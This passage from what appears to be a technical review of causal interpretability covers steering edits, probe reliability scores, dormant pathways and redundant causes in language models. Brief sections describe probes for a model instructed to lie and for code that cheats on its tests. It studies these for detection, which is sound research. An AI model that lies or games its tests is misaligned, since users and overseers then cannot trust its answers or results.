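for values of α from 0 to 16. The steering slope is the average increase in this difference per unit of α. With a slope of 0.1, for example, an edit with α = 8 would multiply the odds of a⁺ against a⁻ by e^0.8, or about 2.2.

Luo and colleagues plot the slopes across layers. The original probe edit had little effect in any layer. Lengthening it to match the transport edit gave positive slopes in some layers, but with no consistent pattern across tasks. The transport edit had its clearest effects in late layers in all three models, and for Qwen 7B the slopes peaked in similar layers in both environments. Neither the shuffled nor the random edits consistently reproduced this pattern.

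They then used the readout to choose the preferred action at each step and the transport edit to push the model towards that action. The table shows results without and with the edits. A loop means the agent alternated between the same two actions at least once.

| Environment | Model | Success rate or mean reward | Runs with a loop | Choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen 7B | 14% → 30% | 85% → 64% | 24.2% |
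| Grid | GPT-OSS 20B | 58% → 64% | 43% → 38% | 16.9% |
| Grid | Qwen 32B | 59% → 68% | 41% → 32% | 37.3% |
| WebShop | Qwen 7B | 0.473 → 0.501 | 7.2% → 6.1% | 42.3% |
| WebShop | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.417 → 0.458 | 15.5% → 14.9% | 16.5% |
| WebShop | Qwen 32B | 0.358 → 0.452 | 2.0% → 1.8% | 55.1% |

Each Grid result comes from 100 maps, so the gains of six and nine maps for the two larger models could easily be chance. The gain of 16 maps for Qwen 7B is less likely to be chance, but part of it may come from a safeguard that replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the best-scoring valid move, unless the unedited runs had the same safeguard.

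The gains show that the readout is good enough to improve decisions and that the edit can change them, but not that the model normally uses value. The readout picks the action, and the edit could push the model towards that action through any mechanism.

### Does the transport edit change only value?

The transport edit follows normal variation, so it also changes whatever tends to vary with value. In WebShop, a higher-value product probably matches the instruction better, so the edit may also add that match. In Grid, blocking a cell changes the map, the distances and often the move the model is about to make. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the change in the prompt may alter more than value.

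The most serious problem is the model's intended move. Late layers at the end of the prompt probably encode something about what the model will do next. If its choices follow value even some of the time, the regression will pick up changes in the intended move along with changes in value. Adding these changes back would push the model directly towards a⁺. This could produce the strong effects in late layers even if value had no effect there.

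The controls don't rule this out. A random vector contains neither value nor the things that vary with it, and rearranging the entries of the WebShop vector gives something close to another random vector. Two other controls would be more demanding:

- Fit the transport only on pairs where the values change but the model's choice doesn't. If the edit still works, the intended move is a less likely explanation.
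- Learn an edit from pairs where blocking a cell leaves the other moves' distances unchanged. Luo and colleagues excluded these pairs from the fit. If this edit works as well as the transport edit, the effect probably comes from the blocked cell and not from value.

Another reason for doubt is that such strong edits are weak evidence of how the agent ordinarily chooses. In Grid, each unit of α is meant to change the difference between two moves' remaining distances by one step. On an open map, those distances differ by at most 2. Obstacles can make the difference larger, but both Qwen models ran with α = 12.5, which must be far outside the normal range for most positions on a map of 25 cells.

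### What the truth probe reads

When an edit guided by a probe has little effect, it may be because the edit's target was poorly chosen. Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B to lie about factual statements and recorded whether it answered "true" or "false". Removing the truth probe's whole direction from one layer flipped 18.1% of the answers. Removing 16 sparse features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's output flipped 12.1%. Removing the 16 features with the largest weights in the probe flipped 6.8%, and removing 16 random features flipped 0.7%.

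Removing the 16 shared features changed the probe's output by only about 5%, which casts doubt on Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that these features carry much of the direction's effect. If the features affected the answers through what the probe reads, removing them should have changed the answers far less than removing the whole direction did. They probably also affect other parts of h that matter to the answer.

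A feature with a large weight contributes little to the probe's output if it is nearly always zero. The researchers therefore also chose 16 features by weight and activity together, without using the model's answers. Removing these flipped 17.6% of the answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction and nearly three times as many as removing the features chosen by weight alone. Much of what the probe reads seems to affect the model's answers, including features that ranking by weight alone missed.

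It is less clear that the model uses this information as information about truth. On 800 statements, removing the shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false". A general push towards "false" would have the same effect. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that about 74 of the 90 flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one. So the edit mainly affected true statements, as expected if it removed evidence of truth. But a general push would also flip these statements first if the model, having been told to lie, was already close to answering "false" on them.

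The researchers also tested a probe for code that cheats on its tests. The sparse features missed most of the relevant information, capturing only 26% of the probe's margin. Removing 50 of these features flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions when the researchers rebuilt the vector from the features alone, but only 2.1% on the real vector. Unchanged model behaviour after such an edit would not have shown whether the model used the information, because most of it was still there.

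### Removing a sign of correctness

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether language models use information about whether their own answers are correct. They trained a probe on one model to predict which problems it would solve, then applied the probe to other models, where it was right 66% of the time. When they removed the directions that best predicted correctness, only 1.5% of the models' predictions changed. They call the information "epiphenomenal", meaning it is present but has little or no effect.

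The evidence for this is thin. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probe had found little to remove. The 1.5% comes from the five problems, out of 800, that all 14 main models solved. That gives at most 70 answers, so a single changed answer is already 1.4%. On the wider set of problems that at least ten models solved, the figure was 5.5%.

A more basic difficulty is that the models had answered all of these problems correctly. If a model loses the signal that its answer is right, there is no reason to expect it to switch to another answer. It might become less confident or check its work, so those are the changes to measure.

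Usama and Chang also consider whether their edit was too imprecise. Switching off single attention heads changed up to 63.3% of one model's answers, but they point out that this disrupts much more than information about correctness.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) report a stronger null result in *ChainSearch*. They trained a small model to combine six numbers to reach a target, writing out each step and going back when it hit a dead end. By the end of a solution, probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 94%. They steered the model with the probes' directions, with differences between average vectors, and with vectors optimized directly to make correct answers more likely. In one comparison on 256 problems, an optimized vector corrected five answers and spoiled three, while a probe-based edit corrected three and spoiled seven.

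The optimized vectors don't depend on a probe, so a badly chosen probe direction can't explain why they failed. But a vector that encodes "you are on the right track" doesn't indicate which numbers to combine next, so a model could use this information and still not solve more problems after the edit. A model would more naturally use it to decide when to backtrack. Steering did change how often the model backtracked, but not in a consistent way that improved its reasoning. A better test would edit the model's representation of a promising position so that it encodes "hopeless", then check whether the model backtracks more often.

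### Unused or badly targeted?

When editing a model's representation has no effect, it makes sense to check whether the edit lasted before concluding that the model doesn't use the information. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) could decode how far a robot-control model had got in a task. They edited the first layer to move this progress forward by a fifth of the task, but probes in later layers detected no change, and the robot's actions didn't move forward either. They conclude that progress is not steerable, which is fair for this edit. But the change apparently disappeared before the later layers could use it, so the result doesn't show whether they would have.

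Another check is to copy in the whole vector from an input where the property is different. If this changes the output and the probe edit doesn't, the output depends on something at that location, and the probe edit either missed it or changed something irrelevant. If copying the whole vector has no effect, a null result from a smaller edit there isn't surprising.

Copying the whole vector also helps to identify edits whose effect is suspiciously large. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a learned direction that moved a model's answer three times as far as copying the whole vector did. The excess may come from the way the direction was trained, because copying the vector already transfers everything the network computed there. Luo and colleagues could make the same comparison with their pairs of Grid prompts. If the transport edit shifts the choice much further than copying the whole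 vector from the other prompt does, it isn't reproducing a normal change in value.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, turn this idea into a measure for a single feature or direction. They take two matched inputs that normally lead to different behaviour, and copy only the feature's value from one to the other. The effect of "installing" the feature is

(change in behaviour after copying the feature) / (normal difference in behaviour between the inputs).

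Suppose marking a cell as blocked in Grid normally raises the log odds of going right by 4. If copying only the value information raises them by 3, the score is 75%. In a second test, called removal, the researchers copy the feature in the opposite direction and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. In a third, called rescue, they disturb an earlier layer, restore the feature later, and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

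Che and Li applied these tests to a feature in Gemma that responds to unfamiliar names. Pushing it far above its normal range makes the model decline to answer, but setting it to values from real inputs has little effect. A direction for refusing instructions did have an effect at normal values, so the tests can detect effects in that range. They also found that installation and removal gave different results for a direction that separates known from unknown names. Installation worked well in Llama but removal didn't, while in Gemma removal had the stronger effect. Removal can fail when other parts of the network hold the same information, so failing one test doesn't show that a feature is unused.

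A positive control like the refusal direction is especially important when an edit fails. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied whether Gemma distinguishes gains and losses that are only on paper from final ones. A direction in one layer separated the two in 91% of new prompt pairs, but steering either way along it did not change the median wager. When the researchers asked the model directly which kind of outcome a prompt described, steering towards "final" raised the share of "final" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and accuracy stayed near chance.

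Walsh and Barkett think the most likely explanation is that the information doesn't reach the part of the model that sets the wager. They argue that reversing even a weak edit should have pushed wagers in the opposite direction, but reversing a badly aimed edit might not. Their edit barely affected the model's answer to a question about the property itself, so it is weak evidence about the wager.

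A small change in an edit's direction can greatly change its effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction that detected a behaviour perfectly failed to control it. Turning that direction by 15° towards one that did control the behaviour made the model refuse 73% and 60% of questions in two new categories. After such a turn, 97% of the edit's strength still lies along the original direction, so the part outside that direction can turn a null result into a large effect. The researchers chose the new direction for its effect on behaviour, so this result doesn't show that the model uses what the detector reads.

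In Grid, a convincing case that the model doesn't use value would need three results. Copying the whole vector between two prompts would have to change the preferred move. Copying only the value information, whether to add it or remove it, would have to change what later probes read but not the preferred move. The same kind of edit to something the move clearly depends on, such as which neighbouring cells are blocked, would have to change the preferred move. Even then, the result would apply only to the value information in that layer, because the model could still be using another copy elsewhere.

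## How can an edit give a false answer?

An edit can make two unrelated heads look connected if it changes the wrong thing, or hide a real connection if it changes too little. Even an edit that works as intended can mislead, because it may put the network in a state that no real input produces, or because another part of the network may compensate for the change.

### Completeness and selectivity

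Suppose an experimenter edits a vector h so that it encodes a plural subject instead of a singular one. Canby and colleagues measure such an edit's completeness (how fully it changes the subject's number) and selectivity (how little it changes other properties).

The experimenter can't use the probe that guided the edit to check whether the edit changed the intended property or whether it also changed others, because they chose the edit to change that probe's output. Canby and colleagues therefore train validation probes on separate sentences and apply them to the representation h before and after the edit. One probe predicts the property that should change, and another predicts a property that shouldn't.

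Let p be the first validation probe's probabilities after the edit, and t the intended ones, such as 100% plural. Completeness is

C = 1 − d(p, t),

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If a property has only two values, d is simply the difference in the probability of one of them. Now let q and q′ be the second probe's probabilities before and after the edit, and m the largest distance that any edit could have moved them. Selectivity is

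S = 1 − d(q, q′) / m.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS / (C + S).

If the first probe gives "plural" a probability of 90% after the edit, C is 0.9. If the second probe's probability of "singular" drops from 80% to 50%, d is 0.3, m is 0.8, and S is 0.625. The reliability, which is the harmonic mean of C and S, is about 0.74. The harmonic mean gives a score of 0 to an edit that did nothing, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5 because such an edit is perfectly selective.

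When the aim is to remove a property, the validation probe should assign equal probability to each value after the edit. For a property with two values, completeness is then 1 − 2d(p, t), where t is 50% for each value.

### Scores for six kinds of edit

Canby and colleagues tested BERT on Wikipedia sentences with a missing verb, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The number of the subject, "boy", determines whether the verb should be "locks" or "lock". The number of the distractor, "keys", shouldn't matter, so they used it to measure selectivity.

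In real text, the grammatical number of the subject is correlated with that of the distractor. In the test sentences with a distractor, about 29% of plural subjects had a plural distractor, compared with 14% of singular subjects. Canby and colleagues removed this correlation from the sentences they used to train the validation probes. They left it in the training data for the probes that guided the edits, because researchers often can't remove such correlations in practice.

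In the final layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the distractor's with 88.4%. The table shows each method at the strength that gave it the best reliability. RLACE, like INLP, removes directions that a linear classifier could use.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
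| FGSM | Gradient, new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient, new value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient, new value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

A completeness of 0.33 is low for an edit that is supposed to remove a property. After INLP, the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of 83% on average. Some information about number may have survived in a nonlinear form, which INLP doesn't target. Canby and colleagues suggest another explanation. Every subject in an English sentence has number, so the probe was never trained on vectors like the ones that removal produces, and its confident answer may mean little.

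The ranking of methods by reliability depends on the layer. The three gradient methods had the highest reliability in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep had the highest in layers 10 to 12. The two removal methods came last in nearly every layer. A method chosen because it worked well in the final layer may therefore produce a poor edit in the middle of the network.

More reliable edits also tended to have a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb, which Canby and colleagues take as support for their scores. Before any edit, BERT chose the correct verb 98.6% of the time. At most strengths, AlterRep made it choose the wrong verb almost every time, as expected if BERT uses the subject's number. Choosing an edit by the size of its effect on the measured head would be a mistake, though, because that assumes the dependence the experiment is supposed to test.

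### How a probe can point in the wrong direction

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe can rely on a correlated property even when the target property is perfectly readable on its own. This happens because standard training favours a classifier that labels the examples correctly and keeps the nearest ones as far from its boundary as possible.

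To see how, suppose h consists of two numbers. The first, u, encodes the number of the subject, and the second, v, encodes the number of the distractor. The training examples are

plural subject: (1, 0.5), (3, 1), (3, −1)
singular subject: (−1, −0.5), (−3, −1), (−3, 1).

A probe that uses only u and a probe with weights (1, 0.5) both classify all six examples correctly. The nearest examples are 1 unit from the first probe's boundary and 1.12 units from the second's. Training therefore favors the second probe, even though v predicts the subject's number only in the two examples closest to the boundary.

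Now remove the probe's direction from the vector (3, 1). The result is

(3, 1) − 2.8 × (1, 0.5) = (0.2, −0.4).

The value of v has gone from 1 to −0.4. A measured head that outputs yes when v is positive would switch to no, so the experimenter would conclude that the head uses the subject's number, even though it doesn't use u at all.

Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of damage in experiments on four datasets. The more strongly the removed property was correlated with a classifier's task, the more task information INLP destroyed, until the classifier did no better than chance. Some classifiers hadn't used the property, but removal either made them less accurate or made them start using it. A drop in accuracy after removal is therefore weak evidence that a model used the property, which is a serious problem for amnesic probing.

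Canby and colleagues reply that earlier critics had tested whether someone could still train a model to use the property after its removal, whereas causal probing tests whether an existing model uses it. They also point out that the critics had tested only linear removal, and argue that the most serious limitations mostly affect removal methods.

Their own scores support this argument for completeness but not for selectivity. AlterRep was slightly less selective than INLP, and the gradient methods were much less so. Unintended changes to correlated properties are therefore a problem for every method in the table.

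Balancing the data that train the guiding head or probe is a remedy, but it works only for correlations that the experimenter knows about. In the example, adding (1, −0.5) to the plural subjects and (−1, 0.5) to the singular ones makes the probe that reads only u the best one. Balancing is also hard to apply when somebody else has already trained the guiding head together with the network.

### Validation probes are also just readouts

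Khorasani and colleagues used the same scores to compare three methods that need a probe with HDMI, which steers using the model's own output. On the Wikipedia sentences, HDMI's reliability in Llama-3-8B was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for the best of the other methods. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, it was 0.89, compared with 0.61.

HDMI did worse on some other grammatical tests. In one set of sentences for Llama, its selectivity was 0.47 and its reliability 0.63, while FGSM reached 0.96. Scores for the same method can also vary widely between models, so an experimenter can't assume that a published score holds for a new network. AlterRep's selectivity on the Wikipedia sentences was 0.65 in Llama and 0.32 in Pythia-70M, while Canby and colleagues reported 0.72 in BERT.

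A perfect selectivity score may also come from an easy test. For the additional grammatical tests, Khorasani and colleagues measured selectivity by whether a probe could still identify which kind of preposition had last appeared before the missing word. In one set of sentences, all four methods scored a perfect 1.00 in both models. Perhaps these sentences hardly differed in their prepositions, so an edit had almost nothing to disturb.

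A more fundamental problem is that a validation probe, like any probe, may detect information that the network doesn't use. Training it on different sentences from the guiding probe keeps the two from sharing the quirks of one dataset, but both may still rely on a feature that the measured head ignores. Neither group trained validation probes on edited vectors, so the probes are least reliable when an edit moves h far from its normal range.

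The scores still make some results easy to dismiss. If completeness was 0.3, a lack of change in the measured head is weak evidence about whether that head uses the property. If the head did change but selectivity was 0.4, another property may have caused the change.

### Activations that no real input produces

An edit can also work through a part of the network that real inputs never activate. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives an example with a small network whose vector h has four numbers. Three hidden units compute

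r₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
r₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
r₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),

and the network outputs A if their sum is positive and B otherwise. Real inputs produce only four vectors, two for each output. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the average A vector and the average B vector, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Vector | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Output |
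|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0), real | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0), real | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), real | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1), real | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits produce the predicted output, but the first works only through r₃, which is zero for every real input. The experimenter would count it as confirmation, although it shows nothing about how the network normally produces A.

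As a check, the researchers move the edited vector to the nearest point between the two real A vectors. That point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero and the output is B, so the false success disappears. However, the check moves the second edited vector to the same point, even though that vector had produced A through r₁, as a real input does. The check can therefore also reject an edit that works through a normal route.

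A dormant pathway can also cause side effects that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the network has a third output, C, whose score is r₃ plus a number from the context, minus 1. For the first B vector, the network normally switches to C when the context number exceeds 1.25. After the edit, it switches at 0.75, so an experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss the change.

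### When is it harmless to leave the normal range?

Swapping in values from real inputs can still produce a vector outside the normal distribution. Suppose the real vectors fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes avoids this. In tests on large language models, the same researchers found that adding average differences, reconstructing vectors from sparse features, and swapping subspaces all produced vectors outside the normal distribution.

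Many such departures are harmless. If the next step multiplies h by a matrix W, adding any v with Wv = 0 to h has no effect on later steps. If later layers respond only to whether an entry of h is positive, changing that entry from 5 to 2 is also harmless, even if it is never 2 when the rest of h has its current values.

With two heads, a change has to be harmless for the measured head in particular, because that head may depend on a direction that has no effect on the guiding head. If the measured head is a linear function of the edited layer, it has no dormant pathway, since the same edit changes its output by the same amount whatever the starting value of h. The risk comes from nonlinear steps between the edit and the measured output, such as those in the decoder of Geva and colleagues' number head.

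As a remedy, the researchers propose penalizing edited vectors that differ from real ones. For each swap, they average real vectors that have the values the edited vector is supposed to encode. While searching for a subspace to swap, they penalize the distance between the edited vector and this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited vectors closer to the distribution of real vectors without making the swaps less accurate.

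In a small artificial network, using only a version of this penalty cut the departure along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while swap accuracy stayed above 99%. The subspaces also worked better on classes left out of the search. But the penalty reduces all departures, harmless or not, and the researchers say it doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

### Can an experimenter detect a dormant pathway?

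Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from real vectors is a good warning sign. If it were, the edits that succeed for the wrong reason should be the most distant. In four language models, they planted pathways that were inactive on all the test prompts but could become active after an edit. They could switch these pathways off, so they knew which successful edits depended on them.

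In one task, the edits tried to change the continuation of sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" from the expected "he" to "she". The distance from the nearest real vector separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and type of pathway, where 0.5 is chance. Edits that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to real vectors than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to switch the output through a planted pathway, while a genuine change often has to be larger. Keeping an edit close to real vectors may therefore not be enough to prevent a false answer.

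They got better results by looking at what the edit did later in the network. They recorded each later neuron's range on real prompts with the same output. They then reran the edited network with every one of these neurons held within its range and measured how much of the preference for the new answer disappeared. When the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their ranges, this test reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00.

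It did much worse when every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unusual, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing each layer's activity with combinations from similar real inputs raised the AUROC to at least 0.73 in most cases, but it was still no better than chance for pronouns in the largest model.

Searching for an edit makes the problem worse. Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on pronouns in models with planted pathways. Except when the pathways kept every neuron within its range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen kept the search away from the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining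 pronoun successes were false, even with the penalty.

Planted pathways show what could go wrong but not how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. The main exception was a restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, where the share was about 30% for singular and plural verbs when the search had to avoid only a few directions. The low rates suggest that edits rarely rely on this kind of dormant pathway. They don't rule out reliance on unusual combinations, because the same test detected at most 2.6% of the false successes that Liu and Chen deliberately created with such combinations.

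### When removing either cause changes nothing

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) discusses a standard puzzle about causation that philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if just one of them hadn't thrown, so testing one rock at a time suggests that neither rock broke it.

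Suppose u and v both record whether a town is large, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The table compares a measured head that outputs 1 if either u or v is 1 with a head that outputs 1 only if both are 1.

| u | v | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a large town, both numbers start at 1. Setting either one to 0 has no effect on the first head, but setting both to 0 changes its answer. An experimenter who edits one number at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the head uses neither.

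A single edit can also reveal the dependence. In a small town, where both numbers are 0, setting u to 1 switches the first head to 1. By contrast, the head that needs both numbers shows its dependence when one is removed but not when one is added. Mueller therefore recommends both removing a signal where it is present and adding it where it is absent.

The first head's output can be written as

1 − (1 − u)(1 − v).

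If the experimenter starts at (1, 1) and changes only one number, the product is always zero. These edits can't distinguish this head from one that always outputs 1. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) analyses such hidden terms more generally. It considers all formulas with terms up to the third degree, for parts connected by straight-line relationships. Editing one part at a time leaves 30% of the dimensions of the space of these formulas untested with two parts, and 71% with five.

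In three real language models, single edits gave some evidence of such interactions, but often not much. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction that Kadu and colleagues predicted from the connection between two parts was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they edited both parts together as when they edited only one. An interaction that an experiment could miss may be tiny, though. In a direct test on two connected attention heads in GPT-2, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run.

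### How often does one part cover for another?

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how much a part's effect depends on the rest of the network. In the two-number example, with Y for the head's output, the interaction is

Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0).

The interaction between the two numbers is −1 if either is enough on its own, +1 if both are necessary, and 0 if their effects add up. It equals the effect of removing one number when the other is present minus the effect of adding it when the other is absent, so removing and adding give different answers exactly when the interaction is not zero.

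One study tested GPT-2 on sentences that should end with the name of the person receiving something. When the model ran on a sentence with different names, restoring one attention head's output from the normal run raised the score difference between the right and wrong names by 2.58. Removing the same head's contribution from a normal run lowered the difference by only 0.29, so ranking heads by removal alone would greatly underrate this one.

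Nine other attention heads detect that a name is repeated. Removing any one of them had a large enough effect to rank it among the top 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Restoring only one had almost no effect, because the heads that use its signal still had abnormal inputs.

One backup head had an effect of 0.05 in the normal model and 0.31 after the researchers disabled the main heads that copy the name. Mueller calls this preemption, because the backup contributes little while the main heads are working. Three other heads also looked like backups, judging by their interaction with the whole network, but their effects hardly changed when the main heads were disabled. A score for interaction with the whole network can therefore show that some part of the network compensates without identifying which part.

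Strict overdetermination may be rare. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, where the effects of similar parts usually add up. Each part then has some effect of its own, although it may be small enough to miss. For example, if the measured head averages u and v, editing one of them produces half the expected change.

The choice of inputs also affects the result. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, removing and restoring gave almost the same ranking of GPT-2's attention heads, with a correlation of 0.996. For the name sentences, where the alternative prompt had no repeated name, the correlation was 0.51. A two-head test that swaps between closely matched passages is therefore less likely to miss an interaction, but it may never activate a backup that matters on other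 inputs.

### When effects don't carry through a chain

Dependence isn't always transitive, meaning that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker's life. But it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker, who would also have survived without it.

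Two routes in a network can cancel, like the two effects of birth control pills on thrombosis. Suppose a is a number in H, a later unit computes b = a, and the measured head outputs n = a − b. Then a affects b and b affects n, but changing a leaves n at zero.

This can mislead an experimenter in two ways. First, an edit to H can leave the measured head's output unchanged even if one experiment shows that the edit changes a later feature and another shows that changing this feature changes the output. The experimenter therefore has to test the edit's effect on the output directly. Second, the measured head may use a even if its output doesn't change. Holding b at its original value while changing a would reveal this.

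One exception is a bottleneck, where a affects n only through b, and every possible value of b can result from some value of a. In that case, if n depends on b, it also depends on a. Mueller thinks bottlenecks are unlikely at the level of single neurons or attention heads, because so many routes run in parallel.

A part can also help build an important feature and still have little effect on the final output. The small language model Pythia-70M has a feature that helps it continue numbered lists. Researchers had found this feature but not its inputs, because they kept only parts that affected the model's final prediction. Mueller instead measured effects on the feature and found features earlier in the model that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

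### Which control edit exposes which failure?

Each failure calls for a different control:

| Possible failure | False result | Control edit | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit is too weak or badly aimed | No effect | Copy the whole vector from an input with the intended value | The measured head now changes |
| The edit changes a correlated property | Effect | Change that property and leave the intended one alone | The measured head changes in the same way |
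| The edit does general damage | Effect | Make a random or shuffled edit of the same size | The measured head changes about as much |
| The edit activates a dormant pathway | Effect | Repeat the edit with later activations held to normal values | The effect disappears |
| Another part carries the same information | No effect | Edit both parts together, or add one where both are absent | The measured head now changes |
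| Two routes cancel out | No effect | Repeat the edit with the later part held at its original value | The measured head now changes |

Random edits mostly miss both dormant pathways and correlated properties, because both depend on particular directions. In the tilted probe example, an edit that changed only v would have exposed the false effect, because the measured head's answer would have flipped while the subject's number stayed the same.
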